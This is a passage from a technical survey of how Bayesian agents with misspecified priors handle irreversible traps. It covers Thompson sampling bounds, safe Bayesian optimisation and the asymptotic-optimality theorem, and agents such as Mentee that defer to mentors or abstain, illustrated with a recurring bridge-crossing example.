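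Such swings can also come from the agent's own choices, as Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) show in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*. They study Thompson sampling with two actions and two models. Suppose the first model predicts average rewards of 1 for action A and 0 for action B, and the second predicts 0 for A and 1 for B. The outcome depends on the true averages:

| True average of A | True average of B | What happens |
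|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | Data from both actions favour the first model, so the agent settles on A |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | Data from each action favour the model that recommends it, so the agent settles on A or B by chance |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | Data from each action favour the model that recommends the other one, so the agent switches forever |

In the middle case, an agent that settles on B loses 0.3 at every step and grows more confident. In the last case, the agent keeps taking the worse action a fixed share of the time. If that action had even a small chance of leading to a trap, the agent would eventually end up in one. Dai and colleagues expect that with more models, full switching will become rarer and the belief will more often settle on one model or a small group.

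### False independence

An agent that wrongly assumes independence can remain biased however much data it collects. Esponda and Pouzo give the example of a worker who does not realise that people lose their jobs more often when new jobs are hardest to find.

Suppose good and bad months are equally common. A worker loses a job with probability 0.05 in a good month and 0.25 in a bad one, and an unemployed worker gets an offer with probability 0.8 in a good month and 0.2 in a bad one. The average chance of an offer is 0.5, but five out of six job losses happen in bad months, so workers who have just lost a job get an offer with probability only 0.3. A worker who looks for jobs only after losing one will conclude that the chance is always 0.3, and will accept wages that are too low. Turning down a poor offer would give less biased evidence, but a pessimistic worker seldom does that.

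Wrongly assuming that errors are independent can also make an agent too confident. Suppose three inspectors examine the bridge, each is right 90% of the time, and all three report that it is sound. If their errors are independent, the chance of a trap falls from 0.3 to 0.0006. If they all used the same faulty instrument, their three reports are only as informative as one, and the chance is still 0.045. An agent that assumed independence in the second case would underestimate the chance of a trap by a factor of about 75.

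### Bands that are too narrow

For a Gaussian process, the kernel and its settings determine how quickly the agent becomes confident. The rover in the earlier example used a length scale of 10 metres and estimated a 7% chance of sinking at a spot 10 metres away. If the designer had set the length scale to 20 metres, the rover would have estimated 0.01%, which is hundreds of times too low.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) measures how often such errors lead to unsafe actions. Bayesian optimisation searches for the best settings of a system by trying them one at a time and updating a model, usually a Gaussian process. SafeOpt, a popular safe version, tries only settings for which the lower edge of the model's confidence band is above a safety threshold.

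As with SafeMDP, the valid formula for the width of this band requires an upper bound on the unknown function's norm. Every implementation that Fiedler and colleagues knew of used a rule of thumb instead, such as two, three or four standard deviations. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one simulated function with each of three bands.

| Band | Runs with an unsafe action |
|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 2,862 |
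| Valid formula, with an assumed norm of 2.5, which was too low | 1,338 |
| Valid formula, with the true norm | 0 |

The formula was supposed to keep failures below 1%, or 100 runs. With too low a norm, it failed in 13%.

SafeOpt needs its band to contain the true value at every point and at every step, but a band of two standard deviations should contain it only about 95% of the time at any one point. In another test with 100 random functions, the band missed the function somewhere in 27% of data sets on average. The rate varied so much between functions that the average is a poor estimate for any one of them.

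If the designer assumes a very large norm, the band becomes so wide that no new setting passes the safety test and exploration stops. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) states that, to its authors' knowledge, engineers currently have no way to derive a limit on the norm from what they usually know about a system.

Fiedler and colleagues propose a version called LoSBO, whose safety depends instead on the noise and the function's rate of change staying within set limits. Engineers can interpret these limits more easily, but they still have to know them in advance, since measuring the rate of change would require trying settings that may be unsafe. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the norm from data, deliberately on the high side, and proves safety for the resulting algorithm. According to the paper, the rate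 of change is about as hard to estimate as the norm.

### Approximations that lose the danger

A good prior does not help if the program that updates it drops the dangerous models. If the program represents its belief with a sample that contains no dangerous models, and then only reweights that sample, no later observation can give those models any weight.

An approximation can also leave out the agent's uncertainty about which model is true. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) replaces the explicit prior with a sequence model, which predicts each outcome from the earlier ones. Some methods draw only the next outcome from such a model and act on it. Like the averaged model of the pit, these methods do not distinguish a random result from one that is fixed but unknown. Cai and colleagues found that agents using them can keep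 losing reward at a constant rate and end up far behind simple algorithms. Their method generates the whole sequence of missing outcomes, which preserves this distinction.

### Why experience does not correct the prior

A poor prior usually matters less and less to a passive observer as data arrives, but an agent chooses which data it gets. Cai and colleagues point out that if the prior wrongly makes an action look bad, the agent does not take it and gets no data that could correct the mistake. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own actions but, in general, not the value of actions it doesn't take. *AIXIjs* (2017) explains that a Bayesian agent eventually stops exploring.

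If the prior makes an action look too good, the agent takes it and gets the evidence. *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (Shufaro, Benor and Mannor, 2026) calculates the resulting loss when mistakes are reversible. Its example is choosing among eight doses of a chemotherapy drug for one patient. The prior gives a probability of 0.8 to the wrong dose being the best, and the best dose succeeds 20 percentage points more often. In the worst case, any method that prefers the dose it considers most likely to be best must give at least 30 worse doses, on average, before it identifies the best one with 99% confidence.

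This minimum grows only with the logarithm of the prior odds. If the prior put 99.9% probability on the wrong dose, the minimum would rise from 30 to 47. An agent that can try again many times can therefore tolerate an overconfident prior. At the bridge, the agent cannot try again after the first bad result, so even a perfect update would be useless.

### How the loss grows with the error

Small errors in a prior should do less harm than large ones. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, proved a bound of this kind for Thompson sampling. Let ε be the total variation distance between the true prior and the agent's, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Over H steps, with average rewards that differ by at most B, the wrong prior costs at most

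2H² × ε × B

The bound grows with the square of H because a wrong prior can cause an error at any of the H steps, and each error can affect the rewards of the whole run. With B = 1, ten steps and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.2 out of a possible 10. With 100 steps, it is at most 20 out of a possible 100. Simchowitz and colleagues found pairs of priors for which the loss is about a quarter of the bound, so in the worst case it does grow this fast.

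The bound is useful only for small errors in the prior. At the bridge, the priors 0.05 and 0.3 are 0.25 apart, so over ten steps the bound is 50, five times the largest possible loss. The bound is also relative to an agent that uses Thompson sampling with the right prior, and that agent soon crosses the bridge too.

Not every Bayesian method has such a bound. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes a particular action whenever its prior assigns any nonzero probability to that action being best. An arbitrarily small change in the prior can reverse this agent's behaviour.

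If an agent plans exactly, the loss from a wrong prior has a simpler limit. Changing the prior by a distance of ε changes the expected return of any plan by at most ε times the range of possible returns, so planning with the wrong prior loses at most twice that. In the bridge example, returns lie between 0 and 1, and using a prior of 0.05 instead of 0.3 is a distance of 0.25, so the loss is at most 0.5. The actual loss is only 0.02, because crossing at once is nearly as good on average as inspecting first. But the chance of ruin rises from 3% to 30%, so a small loss in expected return can come with a large increase in the chance of harm.

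Cai and colleagues obtained a bound that depends on the KL divergence D between the true and assumed priors for each action. With K independent actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and T steps, the average loss per step under Thompson sampling is at most

√(K ln K / 2T) + √(K × D / 2)

With ten actions and D = 0.001, the first term is 0.11 after 1,000 steps and 0.01 after 100,000. The second term stays at 0.07 however long the agent runs. According to *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025), the worst mistake is to give the best action too small a chance of being best.

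Older proofs show that Thompson sampling eventually does well from any fixed prior that gives the truth some weight, as long as mistakes are reversible. Cai and colleagues explain that these proofs are compatible with the worst-case results because they keep the problem fixed as the run gets longer, whereas the worst-case results allow a harder problem for each length of run. In one worst-case result, the total loss grows with √(T/ρ), where T is the length of the run and ρ is the prior weight of the truth. Lowering that weight from one in a hundred to one in a million makes the loss a hundred times larger.

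For MDPs, *EUBRL* (2025) gives a regret bound in which the prior affects terms separate from the one that grows with √T. One of these terms contains the factor S²A/(1 − γ)², for S states and A actions. With 100 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.9, this factor is four million, so the bound is weak unless the run is very long.

### Checking a prior before the agent acts

The easiest way to check a prior is to draw models from it and look at what happens in them. If a simulated robot falls into a trap on a fifth of its untried actions, as it can under a uniform Dirichlet prior, a designer who knows the robot will see that the prior is wrong. This check finds only errors that the designer can recognise, and it cannot show that a model is missing from the prior.

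Simulation can also test the whole agent. Cai and colleagues proved a limit on how far any policy's real loss can exceed its simulated loss. The limit depends on how much worse the simulator predicts outcomes than the true model would. Good prediction on recorded data is therefore valuable, but nobody knows how well the true model would predict, so the size of the limit remains uncertain. The proof also assumes that actions are independent and that their results do not change over time, so it does not cover traps.

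Recorded data can show whether a prior is calibrated. If the prior gives many actions a 5% chance of harm, about 5% of them should have caused harm. In the bridge example, a fairly small record can expose a large error. If 30% of bridges are traps, the chance of finding at most one trap among 20 is below 1%. Rare dangers require much more data, just as they require more simulated runs. Records also contain few examples of actions that people avoided because they looked dangerous.

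A model that predicts well on average can still lead to bad decisions. Shufaro and colleagues point out that an accurate model can rank two neighbouring doses in the wrong order. A model that overestimates the effect of every dose by the same amount still recommends the right one. They therefore count only the errors a model makes when comparing policies that might be best. From this they derive a limit on the error. A model above the limit cannot reduce the number of trials by a chosen factor, though staying below it does not guarantee that the model is useful.

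In a simulated chemotherapy trial, a prior based on the drug's known behaviour in the body cut the total loss by a factor of 1.79 compared with standard dosing, and it did better than standard dosing under every calibration error tested. The same study shows that a prior sensitive to changes in the patient population can lose half of its information about the best policy after a small change, so a check on last year's patients may not hold for this year's. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a bound on regret for learning entirely from records. The bound depends on the model's prediction error under whichever policy makes that error largest, and the records may contain nothing like that policy.

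A designer can also check whether the decision changes under different priors. In the bridge example, one who is unsure whether the trap probability is 0.25 or 0.30 should notice that the choice between them determines whether the agent accepts a 25% risk or a 3% risk.

If the designer has no idea of the trap probability, inspecting the bridge and following the report may be a good compromise. That plan is never more than 0.145 worse than the best plan, and its chance of ruin is never above 10%, while crossing at once or staying could each turn out 0.5 worse. But these calculations vary only the trap probability, so they don't show what happens if inspections are right less often than the assumed 90% of the time. If inspections are right only 60% of the time and 30% of bridges are traps, the inspection plan's chance of ruin is 12% instead of 3%.

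### Learning the prior from related tasks

An agent that faces many similar tasks can use the early ones to estimate the prior for the later ones. Simchowitz and colleagues calculated that, with K independent actions that either succeed or fail, the number of tasks it needs grows roughly with K²/ε², where ε is the acceptable error in the prior. If rewards follow a normal distribution and the agent also has to learn which actions are related, the number grows with K⁴/ε², so doubling the number of actions takes 16 times as many tasks.

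An experiment tested this on six actions in two related groups of three, with ten steps per task. After 5,000 exploratory tasks, an agent that learned both the average rewards and the relations between actions did almost as well as one that knew the correct prior. The performance of an agent that learned only the averages levelled off much lower. The relations are very important for safety, but they are also the part of the prior that takes the most data to learn.

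*Modified Meta-Thompson Sampling for Linear Bandits and Its Bayes Regret Analysis* (2024) shows that, for a related class of problems, the loss from a wrong prior disappears as the number of tasks grows. *Bayesian Online Model Selection* (2026) studies choosing among several Bayesian learners during a run, but its analysis still requires a correct prior.

These methods work only if later tasks resemble earlier ones and the losses during exploratory tasks are acceptable. If 30% of bridges are traps, a hundred test crossings would estimate that rate to within about nine percentage points but lose about 30 agents. A designer could run the tests in a simulator instead, but the prior would then be only as accurate as the simulator.

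### Planning for several priors at once

A designer who cannot settle on one prior can give the agent a set of them and have it choose the plan with the highest worst-case expected return. Suppose the trap probability lies between 0.2 and 0.4. The worst-case expected return is then 0.60 for crossing, 0.675 for inspecting and 0.50 for staying, so the agent inspects. If the upper end of the range is 0.85, the worst case for inspecting falls to 0.47 and the agent stays. A wide range protects the agent against overconfidence but can also keep it from exploring, as happens with the fearful agent.

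Sharma and colleagues designed a planner in which the adversary chooses beliefs from a set of this kind. To find a policy, the planner and the adversary repeatedly respond to each other's average past strategy. One version provably converges to the best policy, and a faster version without such a proof gave similar results in tests. Both versions need a finite list of models.

This set is centred on the prior, so it inherits the prior's errors. If the designer gave the trap a probability of 0.05, then q = 0.5 lets the adversary raise it only to 0.10, and the agent still crosses at once. The agent inspects only if q is below 0.19. Dai and colleagues also cite work by Lanzani (2025) in which an agent that knows its models may be wrong can go through repeated cycles of behaviour instead of settling into steady behaviour.

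If the designer left the trap out of the prior, the trap's probability stays at zero no matter what the adversary multiplies it by. The agent then crosses the bridge at every value of q, unless someone who knows the bridge can stop the agent.

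## Asking a mentor when the prior cannot settle the risk

An agent whose wrong prior keeps it away from a good action could correct the error by exploring more, but this can be dangerous. Cohen and colleagues proved that in a dangerous environment, an agent that explores enough to be sure of finding the best policy will sooner or later be destroyed or incapacitated. In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, an online discussion of the result, Cohen concludes that because exploration isn't safe, a person or some other trusted party should do it for the agent.

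### Why enough exploration is fatal

An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, it eventually does as well as possible from the situation it has reached. According to the theorem, for any event E, such as the agent's destruction, an asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause E or lose the ability to cause it. An advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to become incapable of destroying itself, so Cohen and colleagues call an agent in that state incapacitated.

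Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever. The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose the agent tries some plan ten times and then never again, although it keeps getting the chance.
2. Another computable environment is identical up to that point but gives maximal reward forever after the eleventh try.
3. The agent sees the same observations in both environments, so it never makes the eleventh try in either. In the second environment it therefore always falls short of the best possible value, which means that it is not asymptotically optimal.
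4. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every plan again and again. If a plan has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving 1,000 tries is 0.004%, and it keeps falling towards zero.

Step 3 depends on the assumption about rewards, because an agent that already gets near-maximal reward loses almost no reward by ignoring the eleventh try. Cohen and colleagues add that, even without this assumption, the result holds for every asymptotically optimal agent known at the time, including one that uses Thompson sampling. The theorem gives no timescale, so the agent may do useful work for a long time first.

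The crossing example has a shorter proof. If the bridge is sound, an asymptotically optimal agent must cross it eventually, because staying earns only half as much. But the agent can inspect only once, and either report is possible whether the bridge is sound or a trap, so anything it can observe before crossing a sound bridge could also be observed before crossing a trap. It therefore crosses with probability 1 even if the bridge is a trap.

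A Bayes-optimal agent has no such guarantee, so the theorem does not apply to it. It may stop exploring when another try no longer seems worthwhile, but that doesn't make it safe. When a reader asked why the paper did not recommend Bayes-optimality, Cohen replied that how much a Bayesian agent explores depends entirely on its prior. Cohen thinks such an agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but does not necessarily strike the right balance.

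Another reader objected that people know the laws of physics will not change tomorrow, so they don't need to prepare for every computable universe. Cohen answered that people are only pretty sure the laws will not change, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. It has beliefs about the environment and about how the mentor chooses actions. At each step, it lets the mentor act with some probability, and otherwise takes the action with the highest expected return under its beliefs.

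The probability of deferring depends on how much the agent expects to learn. If the mentor acts for the next m steps, the expected information gain G is the average KL divergence between the agent's beliefs afterwards and its beliefs now. In the crossing example, the agent's uncertainty about the bridge is 0.88 bits, and watching the mentor inspect it would remove 0.46 bits on average. The probability of deferring is

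Σₘ 1/(m(m + 1)) × average of min(1, ηG/m)

The average covers the m stretches of m steps that begin now or began in the last m − 1 steps, and the constant η sets how readily the agent defers. The weights ½, ⅙, ¹⁄₁₂ and so on add up to 1. The sum includes long stretches because some things take many steps to learn, and stretches that have already begun so that the agent is likely to keep deferring until those stretches end.

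Cohen and colleagues proved that the probability of deferring falls to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor. They assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy both have some prior weight, that the prior has finite entropy, and that the agent does not keep planning further ahead as it ages. Finite entropy limits how much the agent can learn, so it cannot keep expecting to learn much from its mentor. Once it has little left to learn, it can accurately predict how much reward the mentor's policy would get, and it would switch to that policy if its own got less.

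Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid, where each cell had a 0.2 probability of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps. The conditions were favourable, since the mentor never made a fatal mistake and Mentee's prior included the mentor's true policy.

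Cohen and colleagues warn that only Mentee's exploration is safe. If it generalises badly, it can still destroy itself while pursuing reward. With a 25% chance of a trap at the bridge, for example, crossing at once has the highest expected return, so Mentee crosses at the first step where it doesn't defer to the mentor. The performance guarantee still holds afterwards, because it compares Mentee with a mentor who is in the same trap.

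### Delegating when an action might be fatal

Kosoy measures regret from the start of the run, so it includes the full loss from falling into a trap. The agent can delegate any step to an adviser. In every state, the adviser never takes an action that lowers the best achievable long-term value, and takes an optimal action with probability greater than ε.

The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses, each of which specifies both a transition model and the adviser's policy. It then does the following:

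1. Draw a hypothesis from the belief and follow its best policy for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, check whether the adviser would sometimes take it under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, and the agent takes it.
3. Otherwise, delegate the step and update the belief on what the adviser does and what happens.
4. Discard any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

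Discarding hypotheses lets the agent take calculated risks. Otherwise, one very unlikely hypothesis could block an action forever.

Suppose an adviser at the bridge knows whether it is sound, crosses a sound bridge on 10% of steps, and otherwise stays. Whenever the agent draws the sound model, it plans to cross, but it delegates to the adviser because the adviser never crosses under the trap model. If the adviser crosses, the agent is safely on the other side. If the adviser stays 36 times, the probability that the bridge is sound falls from 0.7 to just below 0.05, and an agent with η = 0.05 gives up on crossing. When the bridge is sound, the agent mistakenly gives up about 2% of the time.

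Kosoy proved that, with suitable settings and a discount factor close enough to 1, the regret is at most

C × [N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + A) × (t + 1)]^(1/4) × (1 − γ)^(1/4)

Here A is the number of actions, t measures how harmful recoverable mistakes can be, and C is an unspecified constant. Values lie between 0 and 1, as in the crossing example. As γ approaches 1, regret falls to zero, and the number of delegations grows only as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the agent's horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is 10,000 times longer, the regret bound is ten times smaller and the number of delegations about ten times larger. The agent can therefore approach the best possible reward even if its adviser rarely takes the best action.

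The bound is very loose for realistic horizons. With 100 hypotheses, ε = 0.1, four actions, t = 9 and C = 1, it falls below the largest possible regret only when the horizon exceeds 600 trillion steps. The proof also requires finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses. The designer must choose the settings in advance for a particular discount factor.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

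Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do not use a prior over environments. They argue that in complex environments it is hard to find a prior that contains the true model, or something close to it, and to compute the posterior. Instead, they assume that advice carries over between similar situations. If the agent in situation x takes the action the mentor would take in situation x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step differs from the mentor's by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

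The agent's score is its chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run, which is the product of its chances at each step. Its regret is the mentor's score minus its own. The agent never observes these chances and learns only by asking the mentor what to do.

Knowing how similar situations are is not enough for an agent to avoid catastrophe while asking few questions. Suppose that situations are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a risk of catastrophe that averages 1 in 40,000. Which action is safe varies independently between sections. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it takes the risky action about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 0.001%, compared with 100% for the mentor. Plaut and colleagues proved that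 if the share of steps on which an agent asks falls toward zero as the run gets longer, its worst-case regret approaches 1.

The agent therefore also needs to know a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. The class must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if the situations are not too concentrated in any one region. The algorithm assigns a weight to each policy in an approximation of this class and uses the weights to pick one. It then looks for the past situation most similar to the current one in which the mentor, when asked, chose the action that this policy recommends. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to update the weights.

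In a run of T steps with n-dimensional situations, the regret falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)). The total risk is smaller for longer runs because the agent uses a stricter similarity test. It therefore asks the mentor more questions in total, but on a smaller share of steps.

This result covers only avoiding catastrophe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues extended it to earning reward in MDPs with traps and infinitely many states. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state but makes a separate run, so the regret includes all the reward lost by entering a trap, as it does for Kosoy. A small error can change which states the agent visits for the rest of the run, so they bound the regret by T + 1 times the bound for avoiding catastrophe. Both the regret and the number of questions then grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

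The table shows what this means per step, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question after a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 3 | 18% | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions to the mentor. The agent must also measure exactly how similar two situations are, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations.

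Existing detectors of unfamiliar inputs can be far from perfect. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* reports tests on the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand over to a mentor for the rest of the level. Several established detectors did no better than handing over at random at the start of a level.

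One of the two best methods asked the mentor with a fixed probability at every step. It worked because an agent that has missed the coin spends longer in the level and so has more chances to ask. Plaut notes that this method would not help if the wrong goal were harmful, since the agent could do the damage before it asked.

### What the mentor has to know

A guarantee of doing as well as the mentor is worth little if the mentor is unsafe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

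A bad mentor can also mislead the agent. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) tested Thompson sampling agents on data from flawed experts. Data from an expert who often chose wrong actions gave no benefit in the worst case. Data that mostly reflected the best action in a world other than the true one could leave the agent with more regret than having no expert.

Cohen and colleagues consider it better to let the mentor veto dangerous actions if the mentor can recognise them. But they argue that in a complex environment, a mentor may never take a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and may not recognise the danger when an agent proposes the sequence. Mentee's exploration is safe from such dangers because the mentor chooses the actions.

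But the mentor's habits don't protect Mentee when it acts on its own. Mentee treats its beliefs about the mentor and the environment as independent, so it learns nothing about the environment from the mentor's choices alone. It could watch the mentor refuse to cross a bridge a thousand times and still think the bridge is no more likely to be a trap. Kosoy's agent does learn from a refusal, because each of its hypotheses covers both the environment and the adviser. If the adviser avoids all bridges by habit, the agent will conclude that a sound bridge is a trap and never cross it.

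Ebtekar and Cohen also designed their agent to return control to a trusted mentor when the uncertainty in its prior indicates that pursuing reward is risky. They proved that the agent's average regret relative to the best of several mentors goes to zero, and that its own policy does not trigger any given event with a short description before a mentor does. The agent can therefore benefit from a mentor's habit of avoiding a danger even if the mentor doesn't recognise it. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent has a similar guarantee, and defers when its mentor seems likely to do better than the agent's own worst case. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent still lacks a computable approximation, and they leave open how to stop it from building unsafe successors.

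### What each question costs

If questions are expensive, the agent has to decide which ones are worth asking. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a rule for an agent that pays to consult a language model. The agent estimates how much it would gain from advice, subtracts a margin for error, and asks only if the result is at least the price. If the margin covers the error in the estimate, no question costs more than it is worth, and skipping a useful question loses less than twice the margin. The proof covers individual decisions and does not bound the regret of the whole run. With a fixed budget, the agent must also consider whether to save a question for later, when it may be worth more.

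An overconfident prior can make advice look worthless. Suppose a mentor knows whether the bridge is sound and answers immediately, but asking lowers the agent's return by 0.05. The agent asks if it expects the answer to raise its return by more than that.

| Agent's trap probability | Gain it expects from asking | Does it ask? | True average gain if 30% of bridges are traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.025 | No | 0.15 |
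| 0.30 | 0.13 | Yes | 0.13 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | Yes | 0.35 |

The fearful agent, which would otherwise stay where it is forever, now asks and crosses if the bridge is sound. The confident agent, which is in the most danger, doesn't ask, and subtracting a margin for error would make it even less willing to ask. A limit on the chance of harm works better here. If an agent had to ask whenever it put that chance above 1%, even the confident agent would ask. But an agent that assigned zero probability to a trap would still cross without asking.

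Questions also take up people's time. Plaut observes that a supervisor may respond too slowly to check an action before the agent takes it, so the agent needs something safe to do while it waits. If each supervisor oversees enough agents, even occasional questions become impractical. Plaut argues that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes settings without at least partial supervision, but expects commercial pressure to lead some companies to do it anyway.

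A mentor can also help without answering questions, which Cohen and colleagues compare to raising children. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that almost every mistake is reversible. They accept the risk of a broken arm but not of a broken neck. The child can then explore and learn enough to later recognise dangers that are too great to investigate.

### When no mentor is available

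An agent with nobody to ask may still have a safe fallback. In the problem Liaw and Plaut study, the agent can abstain for a reward of 0. When it acts, it follows a policy that works well in familiar situations. They measure how unfamiliar a situation is by its distance from one where the policy is known to earn a positive reward. The reward for acting can change by at most L per unit of distance, so acting close to such a situation cannot earn a reward far below 0.

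In a run of T steps, the agent always abstains when a situation is more than about ln T away from the familiar one. Within that distance, it divides the space into small cubes and acts in each cube until it has good evidence that the average reward there is negative. With L = 1 and a million steps, the limit is about 14, so no single mistake loses much more than 14 units of reward. If the agent draws its situations independently from a fixed distribution, its average regret per step goes to zero as the run gets longer, though very slowly in high dimensions. If every situation is too far from the familiar one, no algorithm can guarantee this, because there is no safe place to start learning.

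The model contains no traps, and any single loss becomes insignificant over a long enough run, so the model doesn't help at the bridge. If the agent there can neither ask nor inspect, it has to rely on its prior.

Software agents can often abstain by quitting a task. Plaut reports a test of 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks that involved tools. The researchers added an instruction to quit whenever the model could not rule out negative consequences or lacked the information to act safely. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average safety score rose by 0.40 and the average helpfulness score fell by 0.03. A shorter instruction that only mentioned the option to quit raised the safety score by 0.17. The researchers did not compare these instructions with a general instruction to be careful, so the option to quit may not have caused the improvement.
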